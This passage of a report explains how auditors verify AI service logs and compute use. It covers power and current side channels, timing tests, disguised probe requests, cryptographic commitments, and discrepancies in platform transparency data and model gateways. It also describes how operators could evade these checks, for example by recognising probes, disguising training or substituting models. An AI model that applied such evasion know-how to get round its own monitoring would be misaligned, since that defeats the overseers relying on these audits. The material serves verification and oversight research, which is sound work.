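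These rates do not apply if the operator falsifies the readings. Software on the operator's machines reads the counters, so an untrusted operator could invent values or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore assume hardware that protects the counters, signs the readings and checks that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, such protection does not exist yet. The counters are more useful when the operator rents its machines, because the cloud provider controls the system that reads the counters. If the operator in the running example rented its 100 accelerators, the auditor could ask the provider for the readings.

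### A current probe owned by the auditor

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided the operator's software by clamping a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU. The auditor would own the probe, and the operator could change its readings only by changing what the GPU did or by physically tampering with the equipment.

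The dataset contains 930 five-second recordings of electrical current during ordinary work, sampled about ten million times a second. The recordings cover 17 language models, each during inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier first separated AI work from other work, then training from inference. It reached 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data.

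The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current during the weight update, when the chip spends much of its time moving data. Most of the useful signal was at fairly low frequencies, so sampling 256 times more slowly reduced accuracy only to about 95%. An auditor could probably use much cheaper equipment.

Another 680 recordings contained training disguised in four ways. When tested on each disguise after learning from the other three, a classifier detected at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that looked for the weight update raised that last figure to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it did add some on recordings left out of that calibration.

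All of these results come from a single GPU. To apply these methods in practice, an auditor would need physical access to the machines, protection against tampering and probably a continuous presence on site. That is a lot to ask of an operator whose logs might only be missing a few requests, but it may be reasonable under an agreement similar to an arms-control treaty.

### Comparing the current with the declared work

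A classifier can find training that an operator denies, but it doesn't check whether the machines' activity matches the operator's declaration. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attempted that check in November with a probe on the same model of GPU. He trained his detector only on recordings of the declared work, which consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The detector flagged any activity that looked different from those recordings, so it needed no examples of hidden training.

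In one day's recordings, the detector found all 188 episodes of hidden training, the shortest about five seconds long. The median detection delay was three seconds. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for nearly all of that time and generated text for less than half an hour. No false alarms occurred during text generation, but that period was too short to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 6.3 an hour.

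An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. When Kimpson ran ordinary non-AI calculations without declaring them, the detector was correctly in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

The method depends heavily on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the detector raised an alarm throughout almost all of every idle period, so an auditor would soon notice the mistake. When the recordings contained training, the detector could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. The auditor therefore has to witness the recordings being made and later test the detector with work that should set it off. The recordings should also cover several days, because with a short reference from a single session, the detector flagged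 29% of the same work on other days.

Kimpson tested one small model on one chip. A commercial service would have to supply recordings for every model it offers and for the different loads each one handles.

### A power meter for the whole facility

Fitting a probe to every chip would be expensive in a data centre with thousands of them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) considered having the auditor choose, install and own a single meter on the facility's power supply. They had no measurements from a real facility, so all their detection rates come from simulated power data.

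When many GPUs train a model together, they all calculate and then all exchange results, typically about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Inference has no steady rhythm because requests start and finish at different times. The training rhythm drifts when some hardware slows down, so Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

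The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a false alarm rate of 1%. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

A 1% rate still means about three false alarms a day, since a day has 288 five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from all the windows. For each one they calculated $p$, roughly the share of honest windows that looked at least as much like training, and converted it into a factor

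$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}.$$

The test multiplied these factors together and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A window with $p = 0.01$ contributes a factor of 5, so five such windows in a row are enough to raise an alarm. An unremarkable window with $p = 0.5$ contributes about 0.7, which lowers the product. In 2,000 simulated days without large-scale hidden training, the test raised three false alarms.

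They also simulated eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in all, and the method detected at least 95% of windows in 43 of those settings. A variant tested separately hid 73% of windows, but the day-long test still flagged 87% of the runs that used it. In small training experiments, that disguise also required 93% more computing to reach the same result.

An alarm from this meter shows that something in the building is drawing power in a steady rhythm. That could be training, but it could also be large batches of inference running in step or the chips' own power management. The false alarm rate would also change if a real facility's normal power use differed from the simulation, so an auditor would have to calibrate the meter on a period known to be free of training.

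### Timing and memory tests

If the auditor can't install any equipment, it can still send the GPU a task and time the answer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, developed tests of this kind in February for cases where the auditor trusts neither the GPU nor the computer that contains it. The auditor controls the questions and the clock, while the operator's hardware does the work. There are four kinds of task:

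- a search for an input whose hash falls below a set value, which occupies many of the chip's processors at once;
- a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before, which shows whether the chip worked without interruption;
- a multiplication of large matrices, which is the main operation in AI work;
- a memory test, in which the auditor first stores a large block of random data in the GPU's memory and later asks, at unpredictable times, for a hash that depends on it.

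A GPU takes longer to finish the tasks when it is also doing other work. On an Nvidia T4, the hash search took longer when a small language model was running at the same time, and longer still with a model of 7 billion parameters. A late answer from a chip that the log shows as idle would therefore be a reason to investigate. The memory test checks whether the operator has moved the auditor's data elsewhere to make room for other work. If so, the data has to travel over a slower connection, which delays the answer.

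The first three tasks use a lot of power if the auditor repeats them continuously. The memory test runs only at random intervals, which were up to two minutes in the experiments, and the GPU can do other work in between. Monfared and colleagues offer their measurements as heuristic indicators of use, not as proof. Unlike a current probe, the tests also do not directly indicate whether the competing work is training, inference or something else.

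### What hardware evidence adds to an audit of logs

Power and hardware measurements are best for finding undeclared training and very large amounts of missing work. They cannot identify a missing request or reveal its contents. An auditor who found 242 unexplained accelerator-hours would know the log was probably incomplete, but would need other evidence, such as customers' receipts, to tell which records were missing.

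A rewrite is even harder to find this way, because changing the model version in a record doesn't affect how much electricity the request used. If the old and new versions in the running example have the same structure and differ only in their weights, they perform almost the same calculations, so even a probe on every chip would probably not distinguish them.

An operator could also account for the 242 missing hours by adding 121,000 fake requests of 7.2 seconds each to the log. The auditor therefore has to check separately that the declared work took place, for example by re-running a sample of it on machines the auditor trusts.

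Baker and colleagues combine both checks in their proposal for verifying international agreements on AI. They describe six layers of verification, each meant to provide largely independent evidence:

| Layer | Source of evidence |
|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Protected records that the AI chips themselves produce |
| Network taps | Data that passes between chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power and other physical measurements, with re-runs of declared work |
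| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations |
| Interviews | Staff who answer inspectors' questions |
| Intelligence | States' own information-gathering |

On-chip counters would belong to the first layer if hardware protected them, while current probes and facility meters belong to the third. The traffic hashing that Cankaya and colleagues propose is a form of network tap at the edge of the data centre. It was designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months, not to find 1,000 missing requests. Even at that scale, Baker and colleagues expect that operators could circumvent the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

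The layers that rely on people need less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many staff know about a violation and whether they are willing to report it. These layers could also catch some violations that the sensors miss. For example, an engineer who maintained the old model version would know that it was still answering requests, even if its electricity use looked normal.

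## Planting probe requests: designs and experiments

An auditor can also create its own evidence by posing as an ordinary customer and sending probe requests. Unlike a power measurement, each probe tests a particular record, and the auditor doesn't need to persuade customers to share their receipts.

### How the auditor plants and checks probes

The procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor lists the probes it plans to send and commits to the list, as Zhu and Chang did with their planned transactions. This prevents it from later reporting only the probes that make the operator look bad.
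2. It sends each probe from a customer account and keeps the request, the answer, the times, the usage record and any signed receipt.
3. It waits until the operator has submitted the log or committed to it, and doesn't reveal which requests were probes.
4. It looks for each probe in the log and checks the time, model version, token counts and hashes against its own copy.

An auditor with the full log can do the last step privately. If the operator has submitted only hashes and still holds the records, the auditor has to ask for them. Requesting only the probe records would reveal which accounts sent the probes, so the auditor should request many other records at the same time.

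A probe that is missing from the log reveals an omission, and one logged with different values reveals a rewrite. Probes don't normally reveal fabrications, because the auditor knows only which requests it sent. To detect fabrications, the auditor can also open accounts that it never uses. If the log identifies customers, any record under one of those accounts is a fabrication.

The model version is the hardest field to check. If the operator names the new model in both the answer and the log, the auditor has to recognise the old one from its writing. In earlier studies, trained classifiers told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. But in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell four models from their compressed versions, and accuracy was between 48.7% and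 51.7%, no better than guessing. When asked about their own size or compression, the models answered reliably less than 5% of the time.

Two versions of the same model could be hard to tell apart, so probes are better at finding deleted records than records with a false model version.

### Planted records in older systems

Auditors of ordinary computer systems have long used a similar method, the integrated test facility. McGraw Hill's *Key terms*, a textbook glossary, defines it as dummy records and files that let a system process test data together with live input. An auditor might add a fictitious customer to a company's billing system, enter some purchases, and check the resulting bills against independent calculations. The company usually has to help set this up, so it knows which records are dummies. This knowledge is acceptable when the auditor is looking for faulty software, but not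 when the company might be hiding something.

Database researchers adapted the idea to servers that their clients don't trust. In *Integrity Auditing of Outsourced Data*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2007) considered a company that stores its database with an outside provider and wants to check that its query results are correct and complete. The company inserts a few extra records among the real ones. It knows which of these records each query should return, so if one is missing from the results, the provider has left something out.

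The provider must not be able to recognise the extra records. *Completeness integrity protection for outsourced databases using semantic fake data* describes how to generate records that look no different in meaning from the real ones. The owner generates them with a secret function and can rerun it when needed, so it doesn't have to store a list that somebody might steal.

In these databases, the client writes the planted records and the provider only has to return them, but in a serving log the operator writes the record of each probe. A missing record can therefore be a sign of logging code that skips some requests or of a later deletion.

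Google uses a version of the method on public certificate logs. In Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, Google asks log operators to accept certificates issued under a special Google root, the Merge Delay Monitor Root, so that it can monitor their compliance. Acer (2025), in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, lists checks that certificates are included in the logs, some of which run in near real time. A log operator could probably recognise certificates issued under that root, so they are better suited to finding slow or faulty logs than to catching an operator who cheats.

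### Choosing probes for the running example

Probes work only if the operator cannot tell them from other traffic and they resemble the requests the operator would want to hide. An auditor could send thousands of perfectly disguised probes and still find nothing if the old model never answers that type of request.

The auditor in the running example can't see which requests the old model answers, but it can guess why an operator might keep an old model running. Perhaps some customers' software still requests it by name, or the operator promised long-standing customers more time, or the operator uses it when the new model is overloaded. Each guess suggests a class of requests to imitate. The table shows how many probes would give a 95% chance of reaching the old model at least once, if the guess is right and the old model's requests are spread evenly through the class.

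| Where the old model's requests are | Requests in the class per day | Share answered by the old model | Probes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that ask for the old version by name | 2,000 | 50% | 5 |
| Accounts opened before the promised withdrawal | 10,000 | 10% | 29 |
| The busiest hour of the day | 80,000 | 1.25% | 239 |
| Spread through all traffic | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

The last column uses the formula for sampling an outside list, with the share of requests answered by the old model in place of the share of missing records. The auditor could test the first three guesses with 273 probes. Spreading those probes across all traffic would give it only about a 24% chance of reaching the old model. The auditor could also send the full 3,000 general probes in case all three guesses are wrong, bringing the total to only about 0.3% of the day's requests.

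Some classes are hard to imitate. An auditor that arrives after the withdrawal can't open an account dated before it, so it would need accounts it opened earlier or help from an existing customer. Probes are also easier to notice in a very small class. If a certain type of customer sent only 100 requests a day, 30 more in one day would be conspicuous, so the auditor would do better to send one a day for a month.

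The features may also matter in combination. If the old model answers only requests that long-standing customers send in the busiest hour, the auditor would have to send probes from old accounts during that hour.

### IMMACULATE and the demand for a proof

The experiments closest to planting probe requests are audits in which the auditor poses as a customer to check a service's computation or its bills. They show how to choose the number of probes, when to raise an alarm, and how to keep an operator from adjusting its evidence afterwards. However, none of them checks whether the auditor's requests appear in a log, so they don't show how well probes detect missing records.

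In *IMMACULATE* (February 2026), the auditor checks whether a provider ran the model it advertised. As the provider generates an answer, it saves the model's logits (its scores for possible next tokens) and returns a commitment to them with the answer. The auditor immediately reveals itself and demands a proof. The provider has to recalculate the scores for the same sequence of tokens with the full-precision version of the advertised model, and prove how far the saved scores were from the recalculated ones.

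Small differences are normal because chips round their calculations differently between runs. A cheaper model produces many more large differences. The researchers tested the check on four open-weight models and set its threshold so that it should flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000. They estimated that rate with a statistical model of extreme values because they had only a few thousand answers, and the check flagged none of the honest ones. When the provider used a much smaller model, the check flagged between 42% and 99% of the answers, depending on the model and the type of question. When the provider only reduced the numerical precision, it flagged between 1.3% and 10.3%.

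A low detection rate for each answer may be enough if the provider cheats often. The paper assumes that it cheats on at least 10% of requests, because cheating on fewer would save it little. If $\alpha$ is the fraction of answers affected and $d$ is the chance of detecting one of them, the number of audited requests needed for a 95% chance of at least one detection is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{3}{\alpha d}.$$

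With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $d = 0.01$, this gives the paper's example of 3,000 requests. In the running example, the old model answers only 0.1% of requests, so the auditor would need about 7,100 probes even if the check caught 42% of those answers. To find a deleted record, the auditor needs only about 3,000 probes, because once a probe has reached the old model, checking the log always reveals the omission.

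The 10% assumption is reasonable for a provider that cheats to save money. But an auditor of logs can't rely on that assumption, because an operator hiding a broken promise or a harmful answer may have only a few records to delete.

The paper argues that the proof would also catch a provider that bills for tokens the model never generated, but the experiments don't test this case.

*IMMACULATE* also has a rule for handling false alarms. An auditor that checks 3,000 requests a day rejects the provider only if four or more answers are flagged that day. An honest provider would fail this test on fewer than one day in 10 million. A provider that cheats on 10% of requests, each with a 1% chance of detection, would fail on at least 30% of days, so it would be very unlikely to pass every day for a month.

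The same rule would suit an auditor that looks for probes in a log. Suppose accidental crashes destroy 0.01% of records. If the auditor raises an alarm only when at least four of a day's 3,000 probes are missing, rather than at least one, false alarms fall from about 26% of days to about 0.03%. The daily chance of catching the operator in the running example also falls, from 95% to about 35%, but the chance over a week is about 95%.

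An auditor of logs should not reveal itself as early as the auditor in *IMMACULATE* does, because the operator may not yet have committed to the probe's record.

### A running test of token bills

The auditor doesn't have to choose the number of probes in advance. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, October 2025) presents a test for detecting providers that overstate their token counts, in which the auditor updates the result after every answer. The same text can often be divided into tokens in several ways, so a provider could report "Morocco" as three tokens when the model produced it as one, and the customer would see no difference in the answer.

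For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text. It subtracts this estimate from the reported count to get $E_i$, the excess in answer $i$. It then updates a running score,

$$M_i = M_{i-1}\,(1+\lambda E_i), \qquad M_0 = 1,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly each answer counts. If the provider is honest, the excess averages zero and the score has no tendency to rise. The auditor raises an alarm when the score passes $1/\alpha$, and in this test $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable chance of accusing an honest provider. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 20. The 5% limit applies to the entire audit, however long it lasts, provided that $\lambda$ is small enough to keep the score from going negative.

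For one of the models, $\lambda$ was 0.07. If a provider added exactly three tokens to every answer, the score would grow by 21% with each answer and pass 20 after 16 answers. With one extra token per answer, the score would take 45 answers to pass 20. Real estimates vary from answer to answer, so the test may take longer. In simulations with three small models, the test detected providers that added up to three tokens per answer after fewer than about 70 answers. The researchers ran 150 audits on each honest provider, with up to 100 answers per audit, and none produced a false alarm.

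The auditor needs the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, which a commercial provider would normally keep secret. Artola Velasco and colleagues expect regulators to require providers to give trusted auditors access in some cases.

The auditor can use the same kind of score when checking a log for probes, which doesn't require this access. Suppose again that an honest operator loses 0.01% of its records, and the auditor wants to detect an operator that deletes another 0.1%. A probe is then 11 times as likely to be missing from the dishonest operator's log, so the auditor multiplies the score by 11 for each missing probe and by about 0.999 for each probe found. Two missing probes among the first 1,800 or so would raise the score above 20. Against the operator in the running example, the test would need between about 1,800 and 3,300 probes on average, and an honest operator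 would have at most a 5% chance of ever failing it.

This calculation, like the rule of four missing probes, treats each loss as independent. But a crash that destroys an hour's log would erase every probe in that hour, so the auditor should check whether the missing probes are clustered before relying on the score.

### Paired questions and inflated answers

A provider can also raise customers' bills without misreporting anything, by secretly making the model write more. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presents an audit for this, which assumes that the provider reports its token counts accurately.

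To test whether the provider has inflated the length of an answer, the auditor sends each question twice, as separate requests, and adds an instruction to one of them that encourages a longer answer. The length of one answer isn't enough to judge by, because some questions need long answers. The instruction normally makes the answer much longer, but it has less effect if the provider has already lengthened the answer. Chen and colleagues found that the first push towards a longer answer makes the model much less likely to stop, while further pushes make little difference.

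The audit uses 20 questions and therefore 40 requests. A question scores two points if the added instruction doesn't lengthen the answer, one point if it lengthens it by 60% or less, and none otherwise. The auditor adds up the three highest scores and raises an alarm if the total is at least three, so at least two questions must score points to trigger an alarm.

Chen and colleagues tested this on four open-weight models and five ways of inflating answers, each of which made answers more than ten times as long on average. Milder inflation would presumably be harder to detect. They varied the share of requests that the provider inflated from none to all and plotted how often the audit raised an alarm. The area under that curve, which summarises performance across all shares rather than at any one, averaged 85.1%. With 50 questions, it rose to 94.4%.

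The false alarm rate averaged 0.02% when the provider gave the model no instructions of its own. When the provider gave it the innocent instruction to be a helpful assistant, the average rose to 1.83%, and the rate for one model was 7.3%.

The researchers also audited 15 commercial services that offer OpenAI's models and flagged seven. Six of the seven scored three, the lowest score that raises an alarm. All seven advertised GPT-5 series models, as did three of the eight services that passed. None of the four services that advertised the older GPT-4o mini raised an alarm. The alarms may only mean that the newer models react less to a request for a longer answer. Chen and colleagues don't know how the services were configured, and they say the alarms don't prove that any provider deliberately inflated its answers.

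An auditor could use paired requests to distinguish deliberate deletions from logging faults. Suppose the operator's software has the fault Jing found, which loses 9.66% of records when two processes write at once. The auditor sends 1,000 questions from accounts opened before the promised withdrawal of the old model, and reworded versions of the same questions from new accounts. If the fault is the only cause, about 97 records should be missing from each group. But if the old model answers a tenth of the requests from the older accounts and the operator deletes those records, about 187 will be missing from that group. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 30 between the groups.

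### When the operator suspects a probe

An operator may treat requests differently if it suspects they come from an auditor. Cai and colleagues describe this problem for audits that use well-known test questions, because a provider could answer those with the advertised model and everything else with a cheaper one. Similarly, an operator that recognised a probe could log it correctly while deleting other records.

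The test is weaker but still useful if the operator recognises only some of the probes. If the operator recognises half of 3,000 general probes, there is still about a 78% chance that at least one of the other 1,500 reaches the old model. If the operator recognises them all, adding more won't help, and the auditor may mistake a clean result for evidence that the log is complete.

An operator that has to guess which requests are probes also risks deleting the record of one, which would give the auditor evidence against it. To be safe, it would have to keep the record of every request that might be a probe. The more closely the probes resemble the old model's usual requests, the fewer records the operator can safely delete.

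An auditor can make its probes harder to recognize by varying its accounts, wording and timing. Chen and colleagues recommend sending requests in random order and at random times, and using several versions of the added instruction. Their audit is partly protected anyway, because one request in each pair is an ordinary question. If the provider stopped inflating answers only when it saw the added instruction, the difference between the two answers would shrink, which would strengthen the evidence against the provider.

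The auditor should also stop using an account after citing one of its requests in a complaint, because the operator can then recognise any later requests from that account.

Real customers' requests are the hardest to recognise as probes because they are ordinary traffic. Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that their test works on token counts that users saved before anybody planned an audit, so a provider that stopped cheating when the audit began could still fail it. Google Chrome's *Opt-in SCT Auditing* describes a similar design for certificate logs. When the browser receives a certificate with a log's signed timestamp during normal browsing, it checks that the log published the certificate.

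An auditor of an AI service could ask customers for old requests after the operator has sealed the log. These would include types the auditor would never have thought to imitate. The probe test then becomes a cross-source check and has the same weakness, since the operator may know which customers are unlikely to help.

### Committing before the auditor asks

Even if the operator can't recognise a probe when it arrives, it may still identify the probe later, when the auditor asks for evidence. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, April 2026) measured how much this matters. In SVIP, an earlier scheme, a provider supplies evidence of which model it used only when a verifier asks. A dishonest provider could answer customers with a cheap model and run the advertised one only to produce the evidence.

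In Liu's design, the provider must commit to the evidence when it answers. It summarises the model's internal activity at each token, puts the summaries in a Merkle tree, and sends the tree's root with the answer. The verifier then picks tokens at random, asks for their summaries, and compares them with reference values for the advertised model.

Liu simulated 11 cases in which a provider substituted another model. The verifier caught none of them when it requested evidence only after the answer, but all 11 when the provider had to commit beforehand. The tests covered models with up to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the models that leading companies sell. A provider could still pass by running the advertised model alongside the substitute, but on the one serving system that Liu tested, this took about 97% as long as honest service.

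The equivalent for a serving log is to have the operator commit to each record before it can learn which requests were probes. This doesn't help if the operator recognises a probe on arrival, so the auditor still has to disguise its probes.

The auditor also needs proof that the operator accepted each probe, as a dispute over a certificate log showed in May 2026. Ayer (2026), in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, reported entries whose timestamps implied that the log had added them too late. The log's operator replied that it had never returned signed timestamps for those entries, and Chrome's policy sets a deadline for adding a certificate only if the log has returned a signed timestamp for it. An AI operator could similarly claim that it never received a probe missing from its records. A signed receipt with every answer would rule out that defence if the audit agreement also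 treated an answer without a receipt as a breach.

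## What comparisons have found in reporting systems already in use

In most experiments on altered logs, the researchers know which records are missing because they removed them, but nobody knows this when two sources disagree in a working system. The mismatch may come from concealment, faulty software, or two departments counting different things. Some of the best-documented cases involve social media companies, which have supplied data about themselves to researchers and regulators for years.

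### The users missing from Facebook's research data

Facebook gave academics a dataset about web links through Social Science One, a research consortium. It covered every link that users had publicly shared at least 100 times since January 2017. For each link, it listed the views, clicks, shares and reactions, broken down by country, age, gender and political leaning. In September 2021, after academics had used the data for about two years, Facebook announced that the dataset was missing about half of its US users.

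According to Engadget's *Facebook has been giving misinformation researchers incomplete data*, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the gap by comparing the research data with a report Facebook had published in August on the most widely viewed content on its site. The two did not match. Until then the dataset had seemed complete, as had the SWE-agent logs with missing tool calls.

The dataset left out users with no detectable political leaning. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) found that these users clicked on fake news much less often than the users in the dataset. Fake news received 10% of clicks in December 2018 in the faulty data and 7% in the corrected data. If the missing half of users clicked as often overall as the included half, about 4% of their clicks went to fake news. Collecting the data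 for longer would not have helped, because every extra month would have left out the same people.

Allen and colleagues' original paper, published six weeks before the announcement, already contained a clue. They had applied the 100-share rule to representative data from Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, and got 7%, not 10%. The comparison didn't show why the figures differed, and the cause could have been harmless, such as a different mix of phone and desktop use.

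The 100-share rule distorted the figure more than the mistake did. The rule raised the percentage of clicks that went to fake news, because people who see a fake news link are more likely to share it publicly. Without the rule, the Nielsen data put the figure at only 2.5%. Facebook had disclosed this rule. Auditors therefore need to ask what a log leaves out by design, as well as whether anything else is missing.

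Facebook blamed a technical error. The evidence fits that explanation, since the omission made Facebook look worse than it was and came to light through one of Facebook's own publications. But the cause made little difference to the researchers. One of them, Megan Squire, said the projects of all 47 people on a call with the company were at risk and some were completely destroyed.

Facebook could also interfere with other sources of data. That August it disabled the accounts of a New York University team that used a browser extension to collect political advertisements. Facebook called this unauthorised scraping. An auditor who plans to check an operator's records against a second source should find out whether the operator can cut off that source.

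### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to submit a record to a public database "without undue delay" each time they restrict a user's content or account. Each record gives the grounds for the decision, its date and whether software made it. The largest platforms also publish periodic reports with totals that should cover the same decisions, so researchers can add up the records and compare the result with the report.

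Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, made the first systematic comparison, using the 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, from September 2023. X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. It submitted about 466,000 records in those 100 days, but its own report listed 2.05 million actions over a partly overlapping 54-day period. According to the report, software took 74% of the actions on accounts, but X had marked all its records in the database as involving no automation.

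A year later, X was still marking 99% of its decisions as entirely manual, according to *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025), which examined 1.58 billion records from March to October 2024. The paper also found errors that an auditor could detect without a second source. On one day in May, TikTok submitted about 12,000 records that dated its decision before the content was published. A basic automatic check would have caught these errors, though they affected only 0.1% of that day's records.

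From July 2025, the European Commission required the periodic reports to follow common templates. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first of these reports with 630 million database records from the second half of 2025. The table shows decisions that platforms made on their own initiative for breaches of their terms and conditions, which is by far the largest group for most platforms.

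| Platform | Database records (millions) | Actions in the platform's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

In the first four rows, the two counts agree to within 10%. At the other extreme, YouTube's report lists nearly 180 times as many actions on users' content as the database does. X submits records only for illegal content that somebody has reported to it, so none of its 20.87 million actions appear in the database.

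Late submission doesn't explain the largest gaps between the platforms' reports and the database. The median delay was about 31 days for X and 18 days for TikTok. But LinkedIn and Snapchat submitted their records on the day of the decision, and their reports still list 27 and 29 times as many actions as the database.

Wrong labels may explain part of Snapchat's gap. About 1.76 million of its records describe a response to a notice of illegal content, but its report lists only 2,961 such actions, so many of these records may be Snapchat's own decisions filed under the wrong heading. Yet Snapchat submitted only 2.45 million records in total, so even if all of them belonged in the table, more than 17 million reported actions would have no record.

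The platforms published the larger totals themselves, so they were evidently not trying to hide how much they moderated. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of reporting run on partly separate workflows. X's periodic report was among the best of the eight and its database records were the worst, so it may even have separate teams. The discrepancy could still be intentional, since a platform might prefer to withhold the details of a decision that a record contains and a total does not. Shahi and colleagues say platforms may have omitted details because of gaps in their internal reporting or to keep their moderation opaque.

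### Mismatches that come from dates and definitions

*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compared the account terminations in Instagram's first four reports with those in the database. An auditor could easily misread two of the four gaps between them.

| Instagram report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9,506,546 | 109,919 |
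| Second | 15,360,549 | 9,041,495 |
| Third | 17,991,379 | 12,560,641 |
| Fourth | 18,462,723 | 23,721,798 |

Most of the first gap, which looks the worst because almost 99% of terminations are missing, comes from the dates the two sources cover. The report covered 25 April to 30 September 2023, but Instagram began submitting records to the database only on 26 September, so the two overlap by five days.

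In the fourth period the database contains 5.3 million more terminations than the report, so missing database records cannot explain the difference. Sekwenz and colleagues identify differing terms as one problem. The reports count "account terminations", while the database entries refer to "account restrictions", which could include milder measures. If the definitions differ, the true number of missing records in the second and third periods could be larger or smaller than the table indicates.

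Confusion over a definition can also make an honest record look fabricated. In 2023, a few hundred of Snapchat's records listed a "trusted flagger" as the source of a notice. National authorities give this status to expert organisations, but they had not yet given it to any. Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat had an internal programme with the same name and had probably confused the two.

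The same study found that automation accounted for 45% of removals in TikTok's report and 95% in the database. But the report covered only September 2023 and excluded advertisements, while nearly all of the database records came from later months. Facebook and Instagram described extensive full automation in their reports but labelled none of their records "fully automated". They may have chosen "partially automated" because people check the software's accuracy, even if nobody reviews each decision.

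Retried requests can cause similar mismatches in an AI service's log. The auditor and the operator should agree on what counts as one event, and on the exact start and end of each period, before comparing their numbers. Otherwise an honest operator has to explain mismatches that come only from differences in counting, and a dishonest operator can use those differences as an excuse for altered or withheld records.

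### Why two reports from one company are weaker evidence

If the operator in the running example deletes its 1,000 records before it calculates a monthly total, the log and the total will match because both come from the same trimmed data. The total is therefore not the outside evidence that Zhao and colleagues' proof requires.

Disagreement between two of a company's accounts is more useful than agreement, because it shows that at least one is wrong or that they measure different things. It doesn't show which account to believe. Giglietto's comparison found a discrepancy even though both sources came from Facebook, apparently because the company had produced them separately and had not compared them. A company that expects such a comparison can make its figures match before publishing them.

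Ordinary discrepancies can also hide a small deletion. The closest pair of totals in the 2026 comparison, for decisions about YouTube's advertisements, differed by 1.5%, which is 15 times the 0.1% of records missing in the running example. The same two sources gave widely different figures for the share of those decisions that involved automation, so a close match in totals is weak evidence that the individual records are accurate.

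Researchers can't check the EU database's records one by one against an outside source, because the records do not identify the content or the user. This protects privacy, but it also prevents a user whose post has disappeared from looking up the decision and reporting that it is missing. Trujillo and colleagues recommend automatically checking each report before publication and hashing each submitted file. These measures would catch formatting mistakes and later changes, but not decisions that a company left out of both accounts.

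### Ten commercial model gateways

Researchers have also begun to test what AI companies report. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* compares ten commercial gateways with the official services whose models the gateways resell.

To check which model had answered, the researchers asked 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography, and trained classifiers on the official models' answers. They also tested for silent truncation, in which a gateway's operator secretly drops part of a long conversation to save money. They told the model two facts early in a 25-turn conversation, changed one of them later, and asked for both at the end. They also recalculated each bill from the gateway's published prices.

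The table shows results for the official service and four gateways. The paper doesn't name the gateways, so letters stand in for them.

| Service | Answers recognised as GPT-5 | GPT-4o recalled the changed fact | Overcharge for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 97% | 5 of 5 conversations | None |
| Gateway A | 97% | 5 of 5 | None |
| Gateway B | 48% | 2 of 5 | None |
| Gateway C | 13% | 4 of 5 | None |
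| Gateway D | 92% | 4 of 5 | 62.8% |

Eight of the ten gateways charged exactly the expected amount for GPT-4o. Of the other two, one overcharged by 7.6%, and the other, which had the largest overcharge, mostly seemed to supply the right model. Gateway C charged the expected price but gave the least recognisable answers, so an auditor who checked only the bills would have passed it.

A rate of 13% makes it likely that Gateway C often used another model, but does not prove it, because a gateway that added its own instructions to each request could also change the answers. Forgotten facts are even more ambiguous, because the gateway might have dropped the start of the conversation or used a weaker model with a worse memory. The official GPT-4o mini recalled the changed fact in only two of five conversations, so without the official service as a reference, the researchers might have blamed gateways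 for the model's own limits.

The bill check also has a gap. Vendors often discount text they have recently processed, but when a gateway gave no such discount, the researchers calculated the expected cost without one. A customer could therefore pay more than the official price even though the bill matched the gateway's published terms.

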